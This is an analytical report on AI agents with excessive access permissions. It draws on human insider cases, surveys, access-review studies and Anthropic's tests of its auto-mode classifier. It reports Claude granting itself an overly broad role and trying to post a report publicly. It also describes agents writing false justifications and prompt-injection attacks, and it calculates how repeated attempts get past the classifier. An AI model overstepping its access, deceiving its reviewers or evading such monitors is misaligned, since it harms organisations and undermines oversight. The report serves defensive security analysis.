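Claude could attempt this only because its credentials apparently let it assign such a role. An agent that sets up billing access for colleagues only needs permission to assign a billing role. If Claude's permissions had been that narrow, the cloud provider would have refused the request even without auto mode.

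Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose the role, which version of Claude it was, or how often this happens. It published the case in an announcement promoting auto mode, along with an experiment in which human reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands. The case shows that an agent can turn a narrow request into a very broad grant of access, but one case can't establish a rate.

Another case in the same announcement resembles the 544 scenarios more closely. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked that too. Claude evidently already had access to the site but tried to use it only after the internal upload failed.

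### Do companies with over-privileged AI have more incidents?

If agents sometimes use spare access, companies that give them more of it should have more AI-related incidents. The most direct evidence comes from Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). Teleport sells software for controlling access to servers and other infrastructure, and it hired a research firm to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders by telephone in December 2025. Of the organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76 percent reported an AI-related incident, compared with 17 percent of those that gave AI only the access it needed.

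Dividing 76% by 17% gives about 4.5, the ratio between the shares of organisations that had any incident. Teleport describes this as 4.5 times as many incidents, but an organisation with one minor incident counts the same as one with twenty serious ones.

Many of the incidents may not have happened, or may not have involved AI. Across the whole survey, 59 percent of respondents reported an incident: 35 percent had confirmed one and 24 percent only suspected one. Teleport doesn't state whether the 76 and 17 percent include suspected incidents, but they appear to. Seventy percent of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same work. If these are the over-privileged group, the overall rate should be 0.70 × 76 + 0.30 × 17, or about 58 percent. That is close to the 59 percent who confirmed or suspected an incident, and far from the 35 percent who confirmed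 one.

The same calculation suggests that "over-privileged" here means having more access than a person would, not necessarily more than the task needs. An agent that watches thousands of servers for intruders may need more access than any single employee.

Groups of 70 and 30 percent would contain about 144 and 61 organisations. With groups that size, a gap between 76 and 17 percent is much too large to be chance. Excess access and incidents are associated in this sample, but there are several possible reasons besides excess access causing incidents.

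One possible explanation for the link between access and incidents is that organisations that use AI more heavily probably give it more access and also have more occasions for something to go wrong. In Teleport's survey, the incident rate was 84 percent among financial firms and 79 percent among software firms, compared with 36 percent in media and entertainment, and Teleport suggests that the first two are further along in adopting AI. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72 percent, compared with 33 percent for the rest. Confidence is unlikely to cause incidents, so something else presumably explains that gap, and it could also explain part of the gap for access. Teleport compares one factor at a time and describes no attempt to separate their effects.

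An incident could also make a company more likely to report that its agent had too much access, because the investigation often reveals it. A company whose agent has equally broad access but has had no incident has less reason to look. The same person also answered both questions in one interview, and someone who already thinks the company's AI has too much access may be quicker to suspect AI when something breaks.

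Teleport (2026) said in its press release that over-privileged AI systems "drive" the higher incident rate. This is plausible, since an agent can't delete a database it has no permission to delete, but the survey can't show that excess access causes incidents or how much of the 59-point gap it explains. A company with many similar agents could measure the effect by narrowing the access of a randomly chosen half and counting confirmed incidents in both halves over the following year.

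## What do insider cases show about access gained through ordinary channels?

An investigation can sometimes establish whether narrower access would have prevented a particular incident, which a survey can't do. Some of the most thorough investigations concern insiders, meaning employees and contractors who harm their own organisation. Much like an AI agent, an insider starts with access that the organisation gave them for work. Official reports often record which permissions insiders used, where they got them and why nobody intervened.

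Removing access that the job didn't require would have helped to very different degrees in four well-known cases. It would probably have stopped both the deletion of US government databases at the contractor Opexus in 2025 and Jack Teixeira's leak of military intelligence. It would have limited what Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA), but it would have done little about Jérôme Kerviel's trading at the French bank Société Générale, because a trader needs most of the access he used.

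### Opexus: access that outlasted the job

Opexus makes software for US government agencies. According to The Record, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked there and had access to two of its systems, one that agencies use for audits and another they use to track public records requests.

The company dismissed both brothers in February 2025. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025) relays the findings of a report by the security firm Mandiant that Bloomberg had seen. Muneeb Akhter deleted 33 databases while still in the online meeting with HR, as well as one belonging to the General Services Administration. More than an hour after losing his job, he copied 1,805 files from his laptop to a USB drive.

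The Justice Department's indictment gives a higher total, alleging that he deleted about 96 databases on or about 18 February. It also alleges that the brothers issued commands to stop anyone else from modifying databases before the deletion. Some agencies permanently lost every records request they had received between 14 and 18 February, and another lost a month of requests.

A periodic review the week before would probably have found nothing wrong, since both brothers still worked at Opexus. The mistake was letting at least one of them learn of his dismissal while he could still log in. Disabling the accounts before the meeting would have prevented deletions during it, but might not have prevented the copying if the files were already on the laptop. Narrower permissions could also have helped, since the brothers never needed to be able to delete whole databases if their work didn't involve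 doing so.

### Teixeira: maintaining a system and reading what is on it

Teixeira was a junior IT specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He helped maintain a top-secret intelligence network, and the account he used for this also let him read the intelligence on it. He posted some of that intelligence in a Discord chat group and pleaded guilty in 2024.

The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) concluded that IT specialists need access to the system to maintain it, but not to the intelligence it holds. Before the Air Force gave Teixeira access, a background check turned up some negative information, which officials didn't pass on to his unit. He received his clearance in June 2021. The check concerned whether he was trustworthy and didn't determine which documents his job required. Many of his colleagues assumed that anyone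 with a clearance and an account could read whatever they found.

The unit also gave him more information than he needed. It encouraged IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The Inspector General found that this made people less sure when to question what a colleague was reading.

The FBI believes Teixeira began posting classified information in February 2022. Colleagues noticed his behaviour four times from that summer on:

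| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top-secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop, without checking that he had shredded it, and wrote a memo |
| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others with information he had no need to know | Ordered him to stop again and wrote a second memo |
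| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and gave security officials a much milder version of events |

His permissions stayed the same. Three people knew they had to report such behaviour but deliberately didn't report it in full. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations in wake of Discord leaks* (2023) reports that the Air Force disciplined 15 people.

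Removing Teixeira's surplus access would have stopped the leak, if technicians could have maintained the network without reading its contents. Where software doesn't allow that separation, a company can still limit what leaves the building. Nobody monitored printing at Teixeira's base, and on a quiet night a crew of three were the only people in the secure area. Print controls might have kept him from taking documents home to photograph, as he did from about January 2023, but they wouldn't have stopped him from posting rewritten paragraphs, as he had done before that.

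### Snowden: a mixture of needed and surplus access

In 2012, Snowden was a Dell employee working as a systems administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. The main public account of his methods is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The report is openly hostile to him, and the public version has many redactions. Committee staff didn't interview Snowden or his co-workers, and relied partly on officials who had read records of interviews with the co-workers. The report is more useful for learning how he got the documents than why he took them.

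He began in July 2012 by downloading internal web pages in bulk. He used two programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and sometimes wrote short scripts to list the pages he wanted. He then used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, which the committee says went beyond what his job required. Some of those employees were deciding whether to hire him for another post. He also asked several colleagues for their login credentials to open files he couldn't open from his own account.

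Two checks came close to catching Snowden. The NSA's network raised alerts for abnormal traffic, but his job included moving large numbers of files between SharePoint servers, so his copying raised none. A fellow administrator also noticed that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most and asked what he was doing, but Snowden named a task that fitted his duties.

In August 2012 he also made a routine request for a different kind of workstation, a physical desktop computer that he would use to run a virtual one. He didn't need special approval because many people at the site already had this kind of workstation. The committee says the setup gave him a loophole to exploit, though it redacts much of the explanation. Like the quota increases described earlier, the request gave him access to no new documents but apparently made it easier to take away those he could already open.

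He nearly gained further access by using material he had already taken, which included the test for a job in the NSA's hacking unit and its answers. He passed the test and received an offer, but the salary was too low for him. In March 2013 he became an analyst at another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, a move the committee describes under the heading "Gaining More Access".

If administrators hadn't been able to open colleagues' personal drives, Snowden would have had one fewer source of documents. He could still have downloaded the internal web pages and asked colleagues for their credentials. How much the restriction would have helped depends on how many of the 1.5 million documents came from each source.

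### Kerviel: access that the job required

Kerviel's unauthorised bets on share prices cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had joined the bank in 2000 and worked in its middle offices, which process and check traders' deals, until he became a trader in 2005. One might suspect that he had kept permissions from his old job.

The bank suspected something similar at first. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008), from the week the bank announced the loss, said he had misused other employees' access codes to cancel trades. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) said that by February investigators had looked into seven suspected cases of unwarranted access and couldn't prove any. They had misread the original evidence. The bank's final report, *Mission Green* (2008), found no sign that he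 had used anyone's login without that person's knowledge. He had brought from his old job a detailed understanding of the bank's controls, which no access review could have removed.

His job was to make small profits from price differences between similar investments, with little exposure to the market as a whole. Instead, he placed huge bets on where the market would go and hid them with invented trades in the opposite direction. He chose kinds of trade that the bank wouldn't try to confirm for days or weeks, and cancelled them before it did. The bank found 947 of these invented trades.

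It also found 115 entries that paired a false purchase with a false sale to hide profits. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in one company at €63 and selling the same number at €53. The entries left him holding no shares but created a false loss of about €22.7 million, which offset real gains he couldn't explain.

One of his methods did rely on surplus access. Trading assistants could enter "provisions", which adjusted the calculated value of a trader's positions. The bank meant only assistants to use this function, but its software let traders use it too. The bank checked provisions at the end of each month, so Kerviel made sure his false ones were gone by then. A daily check would have been harder to avoid, and the bank ran one until 2006. According to the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), it dropped the daily check after automating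 the monthly one.

Blocking traders from this function would still have made little difference. The bank identified at least nine false provisions, and Kerviel's trading assistant had entered seven provisions of more than €50 million, whether or not the assistant knew what they were for. To invent trades, Kerviel needed only the ability to enter and cancel them, which is part of a trader's job.

### Why Société Générale's checks missed him

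Most of the bank's control staff followed their procedures, but the procedures didn't require anyone to examine cancelled trades, and staff rarely looked further than they had to. The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, fined the bank €4 million. It found that control teams specialised by product and had no system for noticing that many anomalies came from one trader. Each team could resolve its own discrepancy without learning about the others, much as an approver can grant an AI agent's request without knowing what access the agent already has.

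Supervision was also weak. Kerviel's manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't replace him until April. In March, Kerviel himself approved the earnings of his main trading account. By the end of that month he had built up a hidden position of about €5.5 billion.

Kerviel's last weeks of trading show how easily a reviewer can close a problem without understanding it. On 7 January 2008, the risk department's system showed an enormous exposure on eight of his invented trades. An employee asked him to explain and later admitted to not understanding his reply. The next day a colleague told Kerviel to correct the trades, so he cancelled them. The alert disappeared, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

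Another department had received a copy of the trading data on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled anything. When it used that copy to calculate how much capital the bank needed, the same eight trades produced an implausibly high figure, which led to him being caught. The second check worked because it used a record that he could no longer change.

The Commission bancaire found that the bank was slow to fix weaknesses in controls and IT security that its internal auditors had already identified, because it underestimated the operational risk in activities with little market risk. Kerviel's managers thought his products carried the lowest operational risk on the desk.

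### Larger samples

Investigators chose these cases for their consequences, so the cases can't show how often insiders rely on access they should have lost. In 2004 the US Secret Service and the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 23 incidents at banks and other financial organisations. In 78 percent of them, the insider was an authorised user with an active account, and in 43 percent the insider used their own username and password.

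In a companion 2005 study of 49 sabotage cases, by contrast, most of the insiders had received administrator or similar access when they were hired, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Many had already left, and they often used shared accounts, other people's accounts or hidden ones they had created beforehand.

A plausible reason for the difference is that someone who steals from an employer over months usually has to keep the job, while a saboteur may act out of anger at losing it. Removing access promptly therefore protects better against sabotage by former staff than against fraud by current staff. Both samples are small, contain only cases that came to light, and date from before most companies used cloud services. They also count authorised access without showing whether the person needed it for work. Teixeira's account, for example, was authorised, but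 most of what he read with it had nothing to do with his work.

### How far agents resemble insiders

*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) classes agents with insiders because they can operate with legitimate credentials. This comparison is sound because access controls don't stop an agent from misusing valid access, just as they didn't stop Snowden. An agent's work also changes over time, as an employee's does, and both can keep access they were given for earlier tasks.

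A company can disable an agent's account without a meeting, so it needn't repeat Opexus's mistake. But an agent may never have a departure date, as an employee does, on which the company would end its access, and its account may stay open after the employee responsible for it has left.

A company can also remove much of what an agent has learned about its systems. Kerviel kept his knowledge of the controls when he changed jobs, but a company can start a new agent session without the previous session's context or saved notes. It can't remove what the model learned in training, which probably includes a lot about common business software.

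### Deterrence and motive

The measurements of cloud permissions and business software showed that most employees have access they don't use, and very few of them do anything like what Snowden or Kerviel did. Companies have been able to grant generous permissions without more harm partly because people have other reasons to behave, including loyalty, fear of prison, and the risk that a colleague will notice. The four cases can't show how strong these reasons are, because they involve only people whom these reasons didn't stop.

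An agent can't go to prison or lose a career, so a company shouldn't assume that surplus access is as safe with an agent as it has been with staff. But an agent also lacks the financial motive an employee may have. Kerviel asked for a €600,000 bonus for 2007, and his hidden trades had inflated the earnings on which it depended. Snowden began his mass downloads about two weeks after a reprimand for an angry email to managers. Such signs can help a company identify a risky employee, but they are of little use with an agent, which can do damage simply by choosing a more powerful tool after an error, as models did in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

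Orders are a weak substitute for removing access, for both people and AI agents. Teixeira's superiors told him to stop at least twice, but he could continue because his account still worked. Parkinson and colleagues found that instructions didn't fully stop agents from using powerful tools either.

### Outsiders who steer the insider

Snowden had to approach colleagues one by one for their credentials, and any of them could have refused or reported him. An attacker may be able to misuse an agent's access just by getting it to read a malicious email or document. The attacker may be a stranger, even though every action in the log comes from a legitimate account. Vetting the agent's owner, as the Air Force vetted Teixeira, wouldn't protect against this.

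The risk of misuse grows with the number of copies of an agent that have access. Suppose an employee with some type of access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. In a team of ten such employees, the chance that at least one misuses it is about 0.1 percent. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent with the same access and individual risk, and the copies fail independently, the chance is about 9.5 percent.

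Copies of one model probably don't fail independently, because they share weaknesses and may read the same files. One malicious document could mislead hundreds of them at once. Incidents would then be rarer but larger, as with clustered approval mistakes. Human insiders can recruit help, but the bank found only one possible accomplice in Kerviel's case.

### Noticing misuse

Colleagues noticed something odd about both Teixeira and Snowden. An agent has no colleagues nearby who can see its screen, so a company has to rely more on logs. Logs can be more complete than a colleague's memory, but alerts based on them can still miss a theft. The NSA's alert for unusual copying missed Snowden's because moving files was part of his job, and a similar alert may miss a theft by an agent whose job is to move files between servers.

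Asking the agent for an explanation is even less reliable than asking an employee. Kerviel had to forge seven emails to support his stories, but a language model can write a plausible explanation in seconds and may not intend to deceive. A reviewer would do better to compare the agent's actions with a record that the agent can't edit, as the bank eventually did by accident.

### When the job requires the access

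Kerviel's case gives the least reason to think that removing surplus permissions will solve the problem. Some agents will be in the same position. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to pay them, so if it pays a false one, reviewers will find no surplus permission to remove. The company needs other limits, such as a maximum payment or a second check on new suppliers.

A company can make this group of cases smaller for agents than for people. An employee's account has to cover everything the employee might do that week, because filing a ticket before each task would be tedious. Software can easily reset an agent's access for each task. A bank, for instance, could have one agent enter trades and another cancel them, with separate accounts and an independent check on every cancellation. Permission to cancel trades would then be surplus access for the agent that enters them, even though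 a human trader needs to do both.

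## How well do approvals and periodic reviews catch excessive access?

Most companies rely on two checks to catch excessive access. An approver reads each request before access is granted, and periodic recertification covers the access that accounts already have. Reviewers miss a lot in both, partly because they lack the facts and partly because they stop checking.

### What the approver sees

A typical access ticket lists the account, the system, the role and a reason. For example, a ticket might ask for an AI support agent to be able to read a shared drive so that it can find product manuals. The approver can judge whether the agent plausibly needs the manuals, but the ticket doesn't show what the agent can already open or whether someone has left access keys on the drive. And if the form has no field for an end date, nobody has to decide when the access should stop.

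The approver often can't look these things up alone. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three non-profit organisations. The people who decided who should have access usually couldn't view the settings that the system enforced, and those who could view and change the settings often didn't know what the deciders wanted. To see the current settings, deciders had to ask an administrator for a report, and one administrator's system couldn't list everyone who could enter a given room.

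Some administrators relied on memory. One asked his colleagues to tell him about every change, and only he understood how the organisation's systems fitted together. Another worked on a file server whose permissions many people could change. He had given up tracking its current state and only checked that new requests didn't conflict with the university's fairly loose general policy.

This study is small and old, and most of its interviews were about doors, but GitLab's process has the same division of labour. A cloud account with thousands of possible permissions is presumably harder to keep track of than a building.

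Access can also become too broad after a sensible approval. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many overly broad settings to administrators changing things by trial and error until the blocked access worked. The study attributes this partly to error messages that don't adequately explain why access was denied. An approver who signs off on a narrow need won't see these later changes.

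### Why refusing costs more than approving

If an approver wrongly refuses a request, the agent can't do its job and the team complains, probably the same day. Wrongly granting a request may have no visible effect for months, or ever. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the same imbalance in periodic reviews. People quickly notice a mistaken removal and the reviewer alone is responsible for it, whereas a mistaken approval goes unnoticed and the reviewer shares the blame with everyone who approved the access before.

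One administrator Bauer and colleagues interviewed disabled accounts as soon as he heard that their owners had left. He then got complaints from departments that wanted a replacement to keep using the old account. Administrators also kept emails requesting changes because they feared being blamed if a change went wrong. Such an email can show that someone with authority wanted the access, but not that the account needed it.

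Refusals can harm security too. *How users bypass access control*, a study of 118 people at a multinational company, examined how access problems affected employees' behavior. If an approver refuses an agent's request for one folder, the agent's owner might lend it a personal login instead, which gives it access to far more. Refusing every doubtful request therefore doesn't necessarily reduce what agents can reach.

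### Pre-approved requests and copied access

IT departments often approve a type of request once and then grant every request of that type automatically. Requests to join the staff wiki might be handled this way. This saves time, and a manager who has already read hundreds of wiki requests is unlikely to learn anything from another.

A rule that automatically approves a type of request can't take into account what a particular account can already reach. In the invented company whose wiki group could also write to the build pipeline, such a rule would have given the support agent a route to administrator access without anyone reading a ticket. Whoever wrote the rule probably had employees in mind, and few employees process messages from strangers all day, as the support agent does. The group may also have gained permissions after the rule was written. A company can keep most of the convenience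 by limiting automatic approval to people's accounts and reviewing the rule whenever the group gains a permission.

Excessive access is even harder to catch when a request copies a colleague's access. "Give the new agent the same access as Maria" is easy to write and sounds reasonable to anyone who knows Maria's job, but it names a person instead of listing permissions, so the approver has nothing to compare with the agent's task.

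Suppose Maria's account has 60 permissions, 40 for her present job and 20 left over from earlier ones. If an agent needs only five of the 40, copying her account gives it 55 permissions it doesn't need. The next team may then copy the agent's permissions. If somebody later removes the 20 leftover permissions from Maria's account, the copies will still have them.

### A test of people who approve an agent's commands

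The best recent evidence on how people approve one request after another comes from Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about approvals.

Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a language model, called a classifier, replaces the person in deciding whether to allow or block each action.

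The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier stopped 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, because the tester approved nearly everything.

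Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even the early rate is low, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

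People approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This alone proves little about how carefully they review, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39 percent of plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts, so they evidently do read and object when the agent presents a whole piece of work at once. Many of these objections must concern the quality of the plan, however, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch a danger.

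### How much this says about tickets

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had an interest in a large gap. It calls the commands clearly dangerous but doesn't say how it chose them. If they resembled the actions the classifier's rules already cover, the 89 percent figure overstates the classifier's performance.

The setting could have biased the testers' result in either direction. They weren't working on their own systems and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which may have made them careless. But people who know they're being evaluated usually take more care.

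In May and June 2026, Anthropic made a second comparison using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4 percent. Users chose their own mode, though, and those who approve actions by hand may do different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

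None of this involved access tickets, and the inference that people who approve tickets behave similarly seems only partly sound. Tickets share the features that probably dulled the testers' attention, since they are short, keep coming and are nearly all harmless. But a manager may see five a week instead of 50 in an afternoon, knows the people who file them and may have to answer for the result. A manager's catch rate could easily be several times higher than 13.6 percent.

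The danger is also harder to spot in a ticket than in a command. An attentive reader can catch a command that deletes a database because the deletion is visible in the text. Closer attention would also help with a ticket for an obviously excessive role, but not with a ticket for a shared drive that holds a key the approver doesn't know about.

### What periodic reviewers find

Recertification gives the company another chance to catch excessive access, and regulators require it in some industries. In theory it works better than approving tickets, because the reviewer sees all of an account's access together and nobody is waiting for an answer.

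Baumer and colleagues measured how well people spot excessive access under good conditions. They asked 102 students, mostly with a background in business computing and IT security, to play the manager of a marketing department and review 160 grants of access, half of which were excessive. Each student had a one-page description of what the department's three teams did, which was enough to judge every grant correctly with some thought.

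The paper's averages imply that the students removed about 61 of the 80 excessive grants and wrongly removed about ten of the 80 legitimate ones. They took 22 minutes on average, or roughly eight seconds per grant. Students who took longer didn't generally do better, but the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than the rest. One student accepted everything and another rejected everything.

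Even with all the facts, a manageable list and no risk of angering colleagues, reviewers left about a quarter of the excess access in place. Real reviews appear to do far worse. Baumer and colleagues cite a case study in which reviewers removed only 1.2 percent of the access they looked at. Ten specialists they asked estimated, on average, that 22.8 percent of access in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive. If that estimate held for the organisation in the case study, and every removal was correct, its reviewers caught about one excessive grant in 19. The specialists were guessing, but their estimate would have to be far too high for the reviewers to have caught most of the excess.

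Several differences could explain the gap between about three in four and one in 19. Half the grants in the experiment were wrong, so a student who accepted everything would soon have noticed a problem. In a company, most access is correct, and a reviewer can confirm forty lines in a row without making a mistake. Company permissions also have obscure names, and colleagues object when they lose one. Two of the four researchers also work for Nexis, which makes the review tool used in the experiment, although the paper reports failures as well as successes and the researchers published their data.

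Some reviews don't happen. In the study by Bauer and colleagues, one administrator sent every decider a monthly list of who had access. Two recipients told the interviewers that they went through the lists only once or twice a year, though they would have liked to do it more often. To the administrator, the monthly check still appeared to be working. When the recipients did go through the lists, they occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access.

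### What helps reviewers

In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who carry out access reviews and concluded that reviewers need to know about users, their jobs, their access rights and how those rights have changed. They then designed a screen called AuthzMap around this information and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants.

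Reviewers worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better presentation saved time but did little to improve their decisions, so a company could easily mistake a faster review for a better one.

Baumer and colleagues preselected "accept" on the review screen for a third of the students, "reject" for another third, and no answer for the rest. Both preselections saved time. With "reject", students removed 77 grants on average instead of 68, but they also removed more access that people needed, and their overall accuracy didn't improve. The differences in accuracy between the groups were small enough to be chance.

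The researchers also regrouped the decisions to estimate how much of the remaining access would have been excessive if the preselected answers had always been right or always wrong. It was 17.8 percent with right answers and 23.8 percent with wrong ones. Reviewers didn't blindly follow the preselected answers, as several of the specialists had feared they would. But they overruled correct suggestions often enough to leave a lot of excessive access in place, so adding good automated recommendations to a human review is unlikely to solve the problem.

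The specialists were more hopeful about splitting a review into meaningful parts, such as everything that belongs to people who have left, or all the critical permissions. A reviewer can then make one decision about an account instead of 60 about its permissions. For an agent, the obvious first question is whether anyone still uses it. Requiring a written reason for each approval is less promising. One specialist recalled a reviewer who typed question marks into every field to get past the check.

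Reviewing an agent's access is particularly difficult because the natural reviewer, the agent's owner, has a reason to leave the access in place. The owner knows what the agent does, but also requested the access and will have to repair the agent if removing access breaks it.

### How people grant data to agents

A company might also let the people who use an agent decide what it may see, request by request. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied how 205 people in the United States make such choices. Participants trained an imaginary personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as booking a trip, they chose one of four answers for sharing each piece of data: always, this time, not this time or never. Five of the scenarios included data that the task didn't need, and every one carried a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

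Despite the warnings, granting too much was far more common than granting too little. 97 percent of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and nobody got every decision right. People were careful with data that sounded sensitive, withholding social security numbers in 46 percent of cases even though the task required them. With data that sounded harmless but unclear, such as the name of a Slack workspace, they shared too much in 89 percent of cases.

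Earlier in the study, participants had picked out the data they thought each task needed, so Wu and colleagues could tell when people shared unnecessary data by mistake and when they did so knowingly. Participants shared unnecessary data 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, and 38 percent of the time when they recognised that it didn't. Telling approvers what a task needs should therefore prevent many excessive grants, but not all. The participants were deciding about imaginary personal data, and employees might be stricter or looser with company data.

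Wu and colleagues also built a model that predicts each person's choices, so that an agent wouldn't have to keep interrupting. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and combines the result with the choices of similar people. The predictions matched the person's choice 85.1 percent of the time, rising to 94.4 percent for high-confidence predictions. Accuracy was 66.9 percent for people with no history and noticeably higher with a history of one to four tasks.

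The 85.1 percent measures only agreement with what people chose. Since the participants shared too much, a model that copied them perfectly would too, without the pause in which a person might reconsider. That may be acceptable for someone's own calendar, where their preference largely settles the matter, but it isn't for company data, because the employee who clicks "always share" may have no authority to give the data away. A company would have to train such a model on decisions that somebody had checked.

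### What an automated reviewer needs to see

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of auto mode, which was built to judge an agent's actions against its user's requests. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could write a persuasive but false reason such as "the user already approved this". It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

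Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the explanations and the file contents made it worse at catching agents that overstep. Without the user's messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

An automated reviewer of access tickets would need similar input. However, the reason given on a ticket is often the only evidence of need, and an agent may have written it, so the reviewer should get the person's original request, word for word. Anthropic met a related problem when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does looks authorised. Anthropic checks the instruction at the handover, while it can still be identified as the first agent's rather than the user's.

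The reviewer also needs the facts that human approvers lack, such as what access the account already has and what the new grant would let it reach. These must come from a source that the requesting agent can't edit. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, suggests that such facts matter. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones its classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it would previously have caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

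That 7 percent is one of several error rates, and they differ a good deal with the material:

| Test material | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% missed |
| 1,053 commands from the tester experiment | 11% missed |
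| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 17% missed |

The first, second and last rows come from the early version and the others from later tests, so the table doesn't rank the materials precisely. The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant to access requests, because those agents were trying to help and went too far, which is probably also true of an agent that asks for too broad a role. That rate is based on only about nine misses in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

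In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Access tickets often contain similarly limited consent. If a manager approved access to one folder last month, that ticket looks like a precedent for granting access to the whole drive, which the manager never approved.

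### Should one AI approve another's access?

One argument for having software review access requests is that it can read the five-hundredth ticket as closely as the first and look up an account's existing access every time, which no manager will do. If the tester experiment is any guide, a company that insists on a human approver may be choosing the less careful reviewer.

An automated reviewer could also make human reviewers more useful. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous and the software performs as the early classifier did, missing 17 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocking 0.4 percent of the rest. It would stop about eight dangerous requests and 40 harmless ones. A person checking those 48 would find a problem in about one of every six, instead of one in a thousand across all requests, and so would have a reason to keep reading.

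One argument against relying on the classifier is that a determined agent, or an attacker steering it, can try again. With a 7 percent miss rate and independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 20 percent for three attempts and 77 percent for 20. The real figures should be lower, because slight variations on one request probably get the same answer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user instead. This limits the attempts, but it leaves the most suspicious sessions to users, who approve 97 percent of prompts.

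Attackers may also target the approver, as in Parisel's example of an agent that writes the evidence for its own request. The published tests provide little evidence about this risk. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, ran 72 scenarios with hidden malicious instructions ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same models resisted all but 0.09 percent of the attacks when they ran without the classifier. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model doing the work, not against the classifier.

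Another objection is that when a classifier wrongly approves a grant, the agent keeps the access until somebody removes it, and the research on recertification gives little hope that anybody will. A bad command runs only once, but it might delete a database that a company can't restore, whereas the company can still withdraw a bad grant before anyone misuses it. The company therefore can't assume that an error rate it accepts for commands is also acceptable for standing access.

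Software also makes more uniform mistakes than a group of managers, who misjudge different tickets. A classifier that wrongly treats a role as safe will approve it every time, for every agent. The reviewer and the agent may be versions of the same model, as they are in Claude Code, and could miss the same problems.

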